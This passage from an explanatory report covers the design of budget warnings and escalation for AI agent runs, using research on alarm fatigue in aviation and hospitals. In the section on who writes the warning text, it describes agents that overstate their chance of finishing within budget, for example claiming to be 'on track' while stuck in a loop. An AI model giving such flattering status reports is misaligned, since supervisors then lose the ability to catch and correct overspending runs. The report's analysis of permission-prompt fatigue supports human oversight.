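People tend to hear a sound as more urgent when its pitch is higher, its pulses come faster or it repeats more often. McAlphin and colleagues used high tones (1,846 hertz) to convey urgency. In one drone study, Graham and Cummings played a pleasant major chord while a drone was on time, a minor chord if it would be late for a minor target, and a harsher interval if it would be late for an important one. In another, Donmez and colleagues used a wristband that buzzed with one motor about every six seconds for a small deviation, and with three motors every 2.5 seconds for a larger one.

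Some differences between signals are hard to perceive. The vest inflated four, six or eight air bladders depending on the target's importance, and most wearers couldn't tell these levels apart. Graham and Cummings excluded an officer with hearing loss who couldn't distinguish a small course deviation from a large one by its sound. A scheme that depends on subtle differences needs testing on the people who will use it.

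The FAA recommends repeating the main warning sound until the crew acknowledges it or the problem ends. A caution sound can play once if the crew doesn't need a continuous reminder. An advisory tone, if there is one, can also play once. Sounds should differ from each other in at least two ways, such as pitch and rhythm, and a cockpit should generally have fewer than ten distinct tones. The FAA also advises against an alarmed tone of voice in spoken alerts, because crews from different cultures may interpret it differently.

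Medical equipment follows a similar principle. The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks them as high, medium or low priority based on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A high-priority alarm sounds in bursts of ten pulses, and a medium-priority one in bursts of three.

A budget warning should be more urgent when the supervisor has less time to respond. If the ring is the same with nine hours left as with nine minutes left, the supervisor has to get up and read the message to tell which it is. On the Friday run, the supervisor can take up to eight hours to notice a warning sent at 03:00, but only half an hour to notice one sent at 10:30. In the $1,000-an-hour loop, only 55 minutes remain when the time trigger goes off, so the first warning already needs the most urgent sound.

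### The channels a supervisor has

A supervisor has no cockpit, but a computer and a phone offer the same three senses:

| Channel | Main strength | Common reasons it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard banner | Explains the problem and stays visible | Nobody is looking at the dashboard |
| Desktop sound | Interrupts someone at the desk | The computer is muted or asleep, or the room is empty |
| Phone push notification | Combines text with a sound or vibration | Silent mode, no data connection, many other notifications |
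| Vibration | Works in a meeting or a noisy room | The phone is in a bag or the watch is on its charger |
| Text message | Stays on the phone and can arrive without a data connection | Silent mode, no signal |
| Phone call | Rings for longer and can wake someone | Silent mode, no signal, a filter that blocks unknown numbers |

The best combination depends on where the supervisor is. For someone working at a desk, a banner with a short tone covers sight and sound, and a vibrating watch can add touch if they are in a call. For someone asleep, a phone call is the most likely to work. A text message should accompany it to explain the problem, because a drowsy supervisor might struggle to remember what the recorded voice said.

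Silent mode appears in three rows of the table, and it also mutes push notifications that a supervisor might otherwise have heard from inside a bag. Phone owners can generally exempt chosen callers or apps from silent mode. Doing this for budget warnings takes a few minutes and could help more than adding another channel.

### Why two channels can fail together

A supervisor who misses 30% of push notifications and 20% of phone calls will miss both 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2) if the failures are independent. They aren't independent if both alerts go to the same phone, because silencing it can make the supervisor miss both.

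Suppose the phone is on silent for 10% of warnings, and the supervisor then misses both the notification and the call. The silent phone accounts for 10 points of each miss rate. Let *p* and *q* be the two miss rates and *s* the share of warnings that the shared cause blocks. If the remaining failures are independent, the share of warnings that both channels miss is

*J* = *s* + (*p* − *s*)(*q* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

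The phone can ring for the other 90% of warnings. Among these, the notification fails 22.2% of the time (20/90) and the call 11.1% (10/90), so both fail for about 2.5% of them, or 2.2% of all warnings. Adding the 10% that arrive while the phone is silent, both channels fail for 12.2% of warnings, about twice the rate for independent channels.

The result gets worse as the shared cause explains more of the failures:

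| Share of warnings blocked by the shared cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 15% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the supervisor misses calls only because the phone is silent. The notification then adds no protection, because it fails whenever the call does.

Adding a third channel on the same phone doesn't help much. If text messages also have a miss rate of 20%, half of it due to silent mode, all three channels fail together 10.2% of the time. Sending more messages to that phone can't bring the rate below 10%. But if the third channel, such as a loud speaker in the bedroom, has the same miss rate and fails independently of the phone, the combined rate falls to 2.4%.

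A less reliable channel can even be the better choice if it fails independently of the first. Pairing the notification with an independent channel that fails 40% of the time gives a joint miss rate of 12%, slightly lower than the rate with the call, which fails only 20% of the time. It therefore makes sense to identify what would stop the first channel from working and choose a second that would still work in those conditions.

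A phone that rings, vibrates and lights up reaches three senses, but a flat battery stops all three signals. The FAA deals with this risk by having manufacturers check whether a single failure could disable both an aircraft system and its alert.

A warning can fail in this way if it comes from the machine the agent is using. When the machine in the Bun port ran out of disk space, a warning program on it could have stopped too. Running the meter and the warning program on a separate machine avoids this. A warning can also fail because the supervisor is asleep, on a flight or absorbed in other work. Only trying to reach a second person protects against all of these.

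## False alarms, too many alarms and supervisors who stop responding

Supervisors may ignore a warning if they have learned that most warnings don't matter. They can learn this even with a good detector if most of the company's runs are healthy.

### Why a good detector sends mostly false alarms

Suppose a company starts 200 runs a day, and four of them exhaust their budget early. Its detector catches 90% of such runs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On an average day, it sends 3.6 true warnings (90% of 4) and 19.6 false ones (10% of 196), so only about one warning in six is real.

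Let *p* be the share of runs in trouble, which psychologists call the base rate. If the detector catches a share *h* of those runs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of warnings that are true is

*V* = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 20 of the 200 runs were in trouble, the same detector would send 18 true warnings and 18 false ones. A company that fixes the common causes of overspending therefore makes each warning less likely to be true, unless it also improves the detector. Catching every run in trouble would raise *V* only from 16% to 17%, but cutting the share of healthy runs wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

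Warnings may still be worth having even if only one in six is true. If each check takes five minutes, 23 warnings a day take just under two hours, and 3.6 rescued runs could easily be worth more than that time. But if the warnings arrive evenly around the clock, seven or eight of them come during a supervisor's eight hours of sleep, which few people would put up with for long.

### Acting on warnings and trusting silence

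A warning system affects what people do both when it sends an alert and when it doesn't. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action when there is no alert.

In theory, a supervisor's compliance with warnings should depend on how often the warnings are true, and their reliance on silence should depend on how often the silence is justified. The example detector stays silent on roughly 177 runs a day and is wrong about two of those runs every five days. Its supervisor has good reason to trust its silence but some reason to doubt its warnings.

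False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to warnings late or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Missed events reduce reliance, so a supervisor who learns of an overrun from the invoice may start checking the dashboard every hour, which takes up the time the warnings were supposed to save. In some experiments, false alarms reduced reliance as well.

Supervisors can also rely on alarms too much. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes how people who use an aid that almost never misses stop checking the underlying data and are especially likely to overlook its first miss. If a budget meter lacks the price of a new model, it will give no warning, and a supervisor who hasn't opened the dashboard for months won't notice.

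Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms. Designers usually set it low because a missed event tends to do more harm than a false alarm.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites two 1995 experiments as evidence that people quickly learn to ignore alarms, or respond to them more slowly, when many are false. In the title of one, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton call this behaviour probability matching, which means that the share of alarms people respond to is about the same as the share that have been true.

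Suppose a supervisor can't tell true warnings from false ones and matches their response rate to the share that are true. A detector that misses more can then rescue more runs:

| Detector | True warnings a day | False warnings a day | Share true | True warnings answered a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% | 0.6 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% | 2.3 |
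| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 1% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 60% | 1.8 |

The last detector misses one run in four, but the supervisor responds to three times as many true warnings from it as from the first detector. Real supervisors should do better than this if they look at the warnings, because they can read the message and open the run.

Other experiments suggest that false alarms do less harm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small traffic display. An aid warned them when another aircraft would come too close, and it was right about three quarters of the time. The aid made as many misses as false alarms for one group of 12 pilots, and four false alarms for every miss for another group of 12.

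The pilots with more false alarms were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless aircraft, and their joystick error was 11% lower. They responded about a second later in some conditions, but the overall difference in response time wasn't significant. Wickens and Colcombe support a low alarm threshold, though they couldn't fully explain the gain in accuracy. The joystick result is unsettled, because Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with this kind of display, reports that aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks.

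The experiment's high base rate limits what it shows about budget warnings. About half the aircraft were real conflicts, so 70% of the alerts were true even though the aid wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless aircraft. If four of 200 agent runs were in trouble, an aid with the same false-alarm rate would send 80 to 90 false warnings a day, and only about one warning in 25 would be true. Wickens and Colcombe caution that the cry-wolf effect may be larger when well under half of alerts are true.

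The strongest evidence against the cry-wolf account comes from real air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared because they were already watching the aircraft.

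That finding shows that people can tolerate many false alarms when they have another source of information, which a supervisor who is asleep or in a meeting doesn't have. The comparison also covered only five facilities, and at each of them a controller could expect far more than one alert in six to be true.

Wickens and Dixon synthesized earlier studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007) to find how reliable an aid must be to help at all. Wickens and Colcombe put the resulting threshold at about 75%. Below it, people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

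Reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, which is misleading when problems are rare. The example detector judges 180 of 200 runs correctly, so its reliability is 90%, well above the threshold, yet five in six of its warnings are false. A detector that never sent a warning would be 98% reliable. Companies should record how many warnings were true and how many overruns happened without a warning.

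### What happened in hospitals

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced about 2.56 million alarms. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

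Even accurate alarms often required no action from staff. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Similarly, a message that a run has spent half its budget may be correct, but if the run is going well, the supervisor has no reason to do anything.

Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

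Bonafide and colleagues measured responses to alarms by filming 40 patients and 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

They then timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was inside. The table groups these alarms by how many needless ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours:

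| Needless alarms in two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: 95% answered within | Ward: median | Ward: 95% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 25.1 min | 9.8 min | 28.9 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 26.0 min | 11.6 min | 63.2 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 33.1 min | 8.3 min | 69.5 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses took more than twice as long, which a threshold based on the ward's median would have missed.

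The study doesn't prove that needless alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse may have known that a particular patient's alarms were harmless. The groups with 80 or more needless alarms were also small, with 27 critical alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a larger follow-up, found that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes (as reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*). Responses became 15% slower with each hour of a shift, and the researchers suggested that years of needless alarms may matter more than alarms in the last two hours (as reported in HealthExec, *Nurse response times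 vary with pediatric monitor alarms*).

But nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, so they seem to have used the type of alarm to judge which ones could wait. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) likewise reports that nurses in another study didn't respond to 67% of alarms, often because they found that no further assessment or treatment was necessary. Supervisors could also keep responding to a budget warning that has its own sound, provided the company uses that sound only for serious cases.

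### How many alarms one person can handle

Process plants have numerical guidance on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, the industry guide behind the 20-minute response time, describes an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable and one every two minutes as likely to be over-demanding. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for alarm systems, similarly describes about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage.

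If each of the 200 daily runs sends a message at each of four percentages of its budget, the supervisor gets 800 messages a day, or one every 108 seconds. That is more than five times the acceptable rate. Only 16 of the 800 messages concern the four runs in trouble. Four of the intensive care beds in San Francisco together produced about as many audible alarms a day.

Timing can make this worse. If all 200 runs start at midnight and spend at similar rates, their messages arrive in four bursts. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, in which an operator can't be expected to deal with each alarm.

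These limits are for operators whose job is to watch the plant, so the limit for a supervisor with other work is presumably lower. The example detector's 23 warnings a day are well within the guidance, but most are false, so a company has to control both the number of warnings and the share that are true.

### Approval requests from AI agents

Nobody seems to have measured how people respond to hundreds of budget warnings from agents. The closest evidence comes from permission prompts, where an agent asks before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

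Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

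The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83% of testers let the command through even early in a session. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller change in real work. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more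 lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. But they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code got better, approving more of it with fewer comments would have been reasonable.

People do refuse requests when there are few of them and many deserve refusal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with 18 actions in a simulated day, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. In an exploratory analysis of seven of the actions, participants whom the software asked for permission each time approved an estimated 40%. Experienced users may also supervise differently rather than less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that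 these users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more.

When prompts become too frequent, many people switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some users had accepted the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Supervisors can likewise mute the channel that carries budget warnings, and then they miss the few that matter.

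Unlike a budget warning, a permission prompt appears while someone is working with the agent, and one click dismisses it. A budget warning with a button that adds $500 would be almost as easy to dismiss, and supervisors might get used to pressing the button without checking the run.

### Sending fewer warnings

The simplest remedy is to stop sending messages that require no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, a hospital study, classifies alerts about the amount of fluid left in a drip as advisory alarms, which report status and require no action. Most messages sent at fixed percentages of a budget are similar and could move to the dashboard. This would remove nearly all of the 800 daily messages, but a time or burn-rate trigger would still have to warn supervisors about runs in trouble. Supervisors would also lose a regular sign that the meter is working,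 so something else would have to check it.

A company should count its warnings before deciding which to remove. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes how staff counted 751 audible alarms over ten hours, 75% of them from the vital-signs monitor. Most of that monitor's alarms were for blood oxygen, and about 63% of those were low-priority alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them.

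Waiting a few minutes before sending a warning would remove many alarms of this kind, and some retry loops also end by themselves. A ten-minute wait matters little when the supervisor has nine hours, but in the $1,000-an-hour loop the agent spends $167 during the wait, which takes almost a fifth of the 55 minutes available. The wait should therefore get shorter as the burn rate rises. The neonatal staff also realised that an alarm might have stopped because a nurse had helped the baby, so a warning that stops may still have been needed.

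Grouping alerts helps when many runs fail for the same reason. If a shared tool breaks and 40 runs start retrying it, one message can list all 40. Its urgency should match that of the run with the least time left. It should also show the combined burn rate, since 40 runs spending $100 an hour each cost $4,000 an hour. But the software may put an unrelated problem in the same group, and the supervisor may then repair the tool without noticing that one run is still overspending for a different reason.

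People may also think more carefully about one large question than about many small ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap must come from what users are asked to approve, because people often have their own ideas about a plan but seldom about a routine command.

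Software can also suppress repeated warnings. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors signal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can last for days, only when it begins and ends. Without suppression, a budget trigger that checks every five minutes would send 108 warnings about the Friday loop in nine hours. Suppression should start once someone has taken charge of the problem and stop if the problem gets worse, for example if the time to exhaustion suddenly halves.

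A permanent mute is riskier, because the person sets it before knowing what it will hide. In the permission-policy study, participants who wrote four rules in advance blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than those who got a prompt each time. That figure covers only the first 94 participants, 16 of whom wrote rules, but the main analysis gave a similar result. A mute that expires at the end of the run would limit the damage.

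Companies can also change who receives the warnings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks and rotation because they still work when a supervisor's judgement has worsened. Rotation takes time from more people, and each new supervisor has to learn what the runs normally do.

### Showing how likely the problem is

A warning can show how likely an overrun is, for example with amber for possible and red for probable. The evidence is mixed on whether such graded warnings help, though they should make it easier for people to decide when to interrupt their work. Wickens and Colcombe cite two earlier studies in which graded warnings improved performance on the task the warnings were about, but in one of them only when people's other task was difficult.

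Their own pilots gained no general benefit from a middle alert level. In the first experiment, the pilots' joystick error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. In the second, three-level visual alerts slowed responses when the joystick task was hard. Colcombe also found that grading the alerts didn't offset the problems caused by a low threshold. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people who received an aid's yes-or-no judgement and its certainty still used it much less effectively than pairs of people used each other's judgements.

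Software could use the grades to choose how to deliver each warning, so the supervisor doesn't have to interpret them. Suppose the example detector gives its high grade to 60% of the runs in trouble and 1% of the others. The high grade produces 2.4 true and two false warnings a day, which is reliable enough to justify a phone call. The low grade produces 1.2 true and 17.6 false warnings a day, which can go on a list.

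The drawback is that about one real overrun a day ends up on the list. If it is a quick loop, it will use up its budget before anyone reads the warning. Someone who reads the list every eight hours can still catch a slower overrun that has nine hours of lead time. The company would also need to check the grades by counting how many high-grade warnings came from runs that were really in trouble. At four or five of these warnings a day, collecting 100 would take about three weeks.

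## What the warning should say

A supervisor who notices and believes a warning still has to work out what to do from its text. The crash of Avianca flight 52 on 25 January 1990 shows how this can go wrong. The crew told controllers several times that they were short of fuel but never declared an emergency. Their Boeing 707 ran out of fuel near New York, and 73 of the 158 people on board died.

### What the crew said and what controllers understood

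The flight was on its way from Medellín to John F. Kennedy Airport. Bad weather and heavy traffic had kept it in three holding patterns for a total of 77 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the radio exchanges, and NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) shows how the two sides came to understand them differently:

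| Time | What the first officer said | How controllers took it | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:44 | "I think we need priority" | The flight wanted to leave the holding pattern soon | It was an emergency |
| 20:46 | They could hold for "about five minutes" | After five minutes it would have to leave for Boston, its alternate airport | It could no longer reach Boston |
| 21:24 | "We're running out of fuel" | The tower controller answered "okay" and didn't tell the next controller | The captain had just ordered him to declare an emergency |
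| 21:26 | "I guess so", when asked if a 15-mile detour suited their fuel | The detour was acceptable | The first engine would fail in six minutes |

The first officer did say at 20:46 that the flight could no longer reach Boston. But a second controller, who was phoning the approach controllers at the time, later said he hadn't heard this. He told the approach controllers that the flight could hold for only five more minutes, and didn't mention priority. They accepted the flight and handled it routinely, and even turned it in a full circle to space it from other traffic. Both sides thought they had settled the matter, and at 21:09 the flight engineer said, "They are giving us priority."

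After the flight missed its first approach, the captain twice told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer answered that he had already told the controller. But while confirming a new heading, he had said only that they were running out of fuel. The NTSB thought the captain's limited English probably kept him from noticing that the first officer hadn't declared an emergency.

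Controllers told investigators that they would have responded immediately to "mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" didn't require a specific response. An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had got the impression from training at Boeing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers.

Nobody on the radio said how many minutes of fuel were left. The only figure the crew gave was that they could hold for five minutes, and the first engine failed 46 minutes after that exchange. Clearer words would have helped most at 20:46, because the crash may already have been inevitable by the time of the missed approach. The crew also asked for priority too late, after they had used up the fuel they needed to reach Boston.

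### "Minimum fuel" and "mayday fuel"

The NTSB listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed because "mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the crew hadn't used them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization has since standardised two declarations. IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, explains the rules that took effect in November 2012. Both declarations refer to the final reserve, the 30 minutes of fuel that a jet should still have on landing:

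| | "Minimum fuel" | "Mayday fuel" |
|---|---|---|
| When the pilot declares it | The flight is committed to one airport, and any change to its clearance may mean landing with less than the final reserve | The flight will land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe airport |
| What the controller does | Gives the expected delay or the distance left, and passes the information on at a handover | Acts immediately to help the aircraft land as soon as possible |
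| Does the flight get priority? | No | Yes |

After a pilot declares "minimum fuel", controllers must also report any increase in the delay, and can then expect the pilot to declare an emergency, according to the UK CAA's *Protecting Final Reserve Fuel and The Minimum Fuel Declaration* (2023). In an emergency, US pilots should give their remaining fuel in minutes (FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*), a figure the Avianca controllers never received.

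If Avianca 52 had landed on its first approach, it would have had about nine minutes of flying left before the first engine failed. Under today's rules, the crew should have declared "mayday fuel" well before that approach.

Standard terms don't prevent every misunderstanding. The European regulator EASA reported in *In-Flight Fuel Management* (2018) that pilots and controllers frequently misunderstood and misused "minimum fuel", and the CAA was still reporting the same problem in 2023. This supports Hart's point, since a standard term only works if both sides know what it obliges them to do.

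A company could similarly agree on two labels for budget warnings. "For information" would mean that the run should finish within budget if nothing changes, and the supervisor doesn't need to do anything yet. "Decision needed" would mean that the run will probably use up its budget before it finishes. At 02:40 on Saturday, the Friday run has about 40 hours of planned work left but only enough money for 9 hours 20 minutes, so it needs the second label. Unlike a pilot, who can't refuel in the air, a supervisor can add money, so the warning should also include a deadline for doing so.

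### What a supervisor needs to know

Sarter suggests that people deciding whether to respond to an interruption may need to know its source, its urgency, what it is about, how soon they have to respond and how long it will take to deal with. She leaves open which of these help most in which circumstances, so her list is a reasonable but untested starting point.

For a budget warning, the list becomes seven items:

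| Item | Why the supervisor needs it | Where the software can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Which run | They may have dozens | The run's settings |
| Which resource | More money won't help if the disk is full | The meter |
| When it runs out at the current rate | To decide whether it can wait until morning | The meter |
| Likely cause | To know what to repair | Counts of repeated calls and errors, or the agent |
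| What is lost if the run stops | To judge whether stopping is safe | The last checkpoint, the record of outside actions and the agent |
| The choices and their costs | To choose without doing arithmetic at night | The balance, the burn rate and the plan |
| The default action and its time | To know what happens if they do nothing | The run's settings |

The third item should be a clock time. If a warning written at 02:40 gives the time left as "9 hours 20 minutes" and the supervisor reads it at 07:00, only five hours remain. The balance also goes out of date, so the warning should include the time it was measured.

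The one-hour average that sets off the burn-rate trigger reacts too slowly to forecast when the money will run out. At 02:40 it is still only $75 an hour, which would put that time at about 15:07, three hours too late. An average over the last half hour gives the correct time, 12:00.

The cost of each choice depends on how much work is left. Suppose the loop makes no progress, and the job still needs the $1,000 the plan allowed for it at 02:00. If the supervisor repairs the loop at 02:40, the run will be about $67 short. If they wait until 08:00, it will have $400 left and be $600 short. The warning should therefore include the cost of waiting, which is $100 an hour.

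Pausing the run also delays the result. If the run resumes at 09:00, it will finish on Monday at 01:00 instead of Sunday at 18:00. Some supervisors may prefer to get up at night to repair it because they need the result on Monday morning.

The warning could also let the supervisor postpone the decision. Sarter describes an experiment by McFarlane that compared four ways of interrupting people. When people could negotiate the timing of an interruption, they were most accurate on continuous tasks but risked dealing with the interruption too late. When they had to respond immediately, they dealt with it promptly but made more mistakes in the interrupted task. A "remind me later" button has the same risk as negotiated timing, so it shouldn't allow a delay past the deadline.

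### Docker's message

When a run reaches a limit, Docker's agent tools automatically display a message with the limit's exact name, the amount used and the maximum. In the documentation's example, a run spent $0.0312 against the $0.0300 limit a developer had set for shell work. The name also gives the setting's location in the configuration file, so the developer knows which line to change. Naming the limit is useful because several budgets can apply to one agent, and the first to run out stops the run.

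But the message arrives after the run has stopped. Docker treats a budget as a limit the developer set on purpose, so its software doesn't offer to continue, and the developer has to edit the file to raise the limit. Before the stop, the only sign is a gauge in the sidebar that turns amber and then red. Docker's software also shares usage data with other programs while the agent works, so a company could use that data to build an earlier warning.

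The message doesn't include the reason the money ran out, so a supervisor who reads it knows how to raise the limit but not whether to. If a retry loop used up the money and nobody has fixed it, the loop may use up the new money too.

### Who should write the text

Software can fill in a fixed template, or the agent can write the warning. An agent's warning can include what it was trying to do, and may mention half-finished work that no counter records. But agents tend to overestimate their chances of finishing within budget. At 02:40, the agent in the Friday run might write "Temporary tool error, retrying. On track to finish Sunday," and a supervisor who read that would probably not step in.

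On Avianca 52, the captain relied on the first officer to report the emergency to air traffic control and had no good way to check what he said. A supervisor who gets only the agent's account of a problem is in a similar position. The agent may also get stuck in a loop and never report the problem.

A template is safer for the numbers, the choices and the default action. It also puts the deadline in the same place every time, so the supervisor doesn't have to look for it. Its main weakness is that it can only describe problems its designer expected. If the software can't identify the cause, the template should include "cause unknown", because leaving the line out could suggest that nothing is wrong.

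The agent could still add one or two sentences, labelled as its own, below the fixed part. The warning should go out on time whether or not the agent has answered. In Docker's test reports, the record of a budget stop can contain only certain fields, and the software limits their length and removes control characters. The same limits on an agent's comment would keep a long explanation from pushing the deadline off a phone screen.

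This recommendation is based on how agents fail, and a trial comparing the two kinds of text might change it.

### Two warnings for the Friday run

Suppose the Friday run is moving a company's supplier records to a new database, and a tool that checks addresses has broken. The last checkpoint was at 01:50, and the default action is to pause the run at 11:30. A poor warning at 02:40 might read:

> Budget alert: one of your agents has used 22% of its budget. Spending is higher than usual. Please review.

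All of this is true, but 22% sounds harmless. Even a run that was on plan would have used 18% by then. The supervisor can't tell from the message which agent it is about, how long the money will last or what happens if they ignore it.

A better warning would be:

> You have until 11:30 on Saturday to decide what to do about the supplier migration, which will run out of money at 12:00. At 02:40 it had $933 of its $1,200 left, and it is spending $100 an hour instead of the planned $25. The likely cause is the address checker, which has returned the same error 130 times since 02:00. Stopping now would lose about ten minutes of work and leave no outside action half finished. You can (1) pause now and keep the $933, (2) repair the address checker and continue, which will cost about $70 more than the budget, or (3) add $500 without a repair, which will make the money last until 17:00. If nobody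 answers by 11:30, the software will pause the run with about $50 left.

With this information, a supervisor who wakes up can pause the run with one tap and go back to bed. Pausing at 02:40 would save about $883 compared with waiting for the default action. The error count helps the supervisor judge whether the suggested cause is plausible before attempting a repair.

The full message is too long for most lock screens, so the first line gives the run, the problem and the deadline. A recorded phone call could use the same line and add the consequence of waiting. A company could test its own version by showing it to a few supervisors for ten seconds and asking them what will happen at the deadline.

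## Escalating an unanswered warning and testing the chain

A supervisor can sleep through even a clearly worded warning. If no one responds, the software has to escalate the warning by sending it through a channel that is harder to miss or to another person. It also needs a rule for when to stop, because repeated calls distract someone who is already repairing the run.

### From sent to acted on

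A warning goes through five stages before it helps a run:

| Stage | How the software can tell | Effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Its own log | None |
| Delivered | A receipt from the phone or mail service | None |
| Displayed | A report that the app showed the message or that the call connected | None |
| Acknowledged | A deliberate response, such as pressing a key | Pauses it for a limited time |
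| Acted on | A change in the run, its budget or its burn rate | Ends it |

A phone can receive and display a message without anyone seeing it. A call may also connect to voicemail, so a recorded warning should ask the listener to press a key to confirm they heard it.

People who have seen a warning don't always act on it. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* surveyed 56 nurses in neonatal intensive care. Most thought that the majority of critical alarms were clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the patient's room. Nurses usually looked at a handheld device and considered what they knew about the infant before deciding whether to go. That may be good judgement, but a record that the nurse looked at the device wouldn't show whether the infant got help.

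Someone who acknowledges a warning is promising to deal with the problem. According to *Escalation Policy Basics* from PagerDuty, a service that alerts on-call engineers, acknowledging an incident stops the escalation and further notifications but leaves the incident open until someone resolves it or the underlying alert clears.

The software can check whether the problem behind a budget warning is over, for example because the run has paused, its burn rate has returned to the plan, or someone has added enough money to finish the job. If the supervisor clicks "resolved" while the agent is still stuck in a loop costing $100 an hour, the warning should stay open.

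### The steps of an escalation

A basic procedure has five steps:

1. Send the warning to the supervisor.
2. Start a timer at the same moment.
3. If the timer runs out without an acknowledgement, use a stronger channel, such as a phone call after a push notification.
4. If the supervisor still doesn't answer, call a second named person, the deputy, who needs a working login and permission to change the run.
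5. If nobody has dealt with the problem by the deadline, carry out the default action.

PagerDuty's software works through a similar list of up to 20 rules. It immediately notifies the person named in the first rule, waits for an acknowledgement, and moves to the next rule if none comes. The wait is 30 minutes by default and can be as short as one minute when a rule names a single person or schedule. The software skips any rule that has nobody on call.

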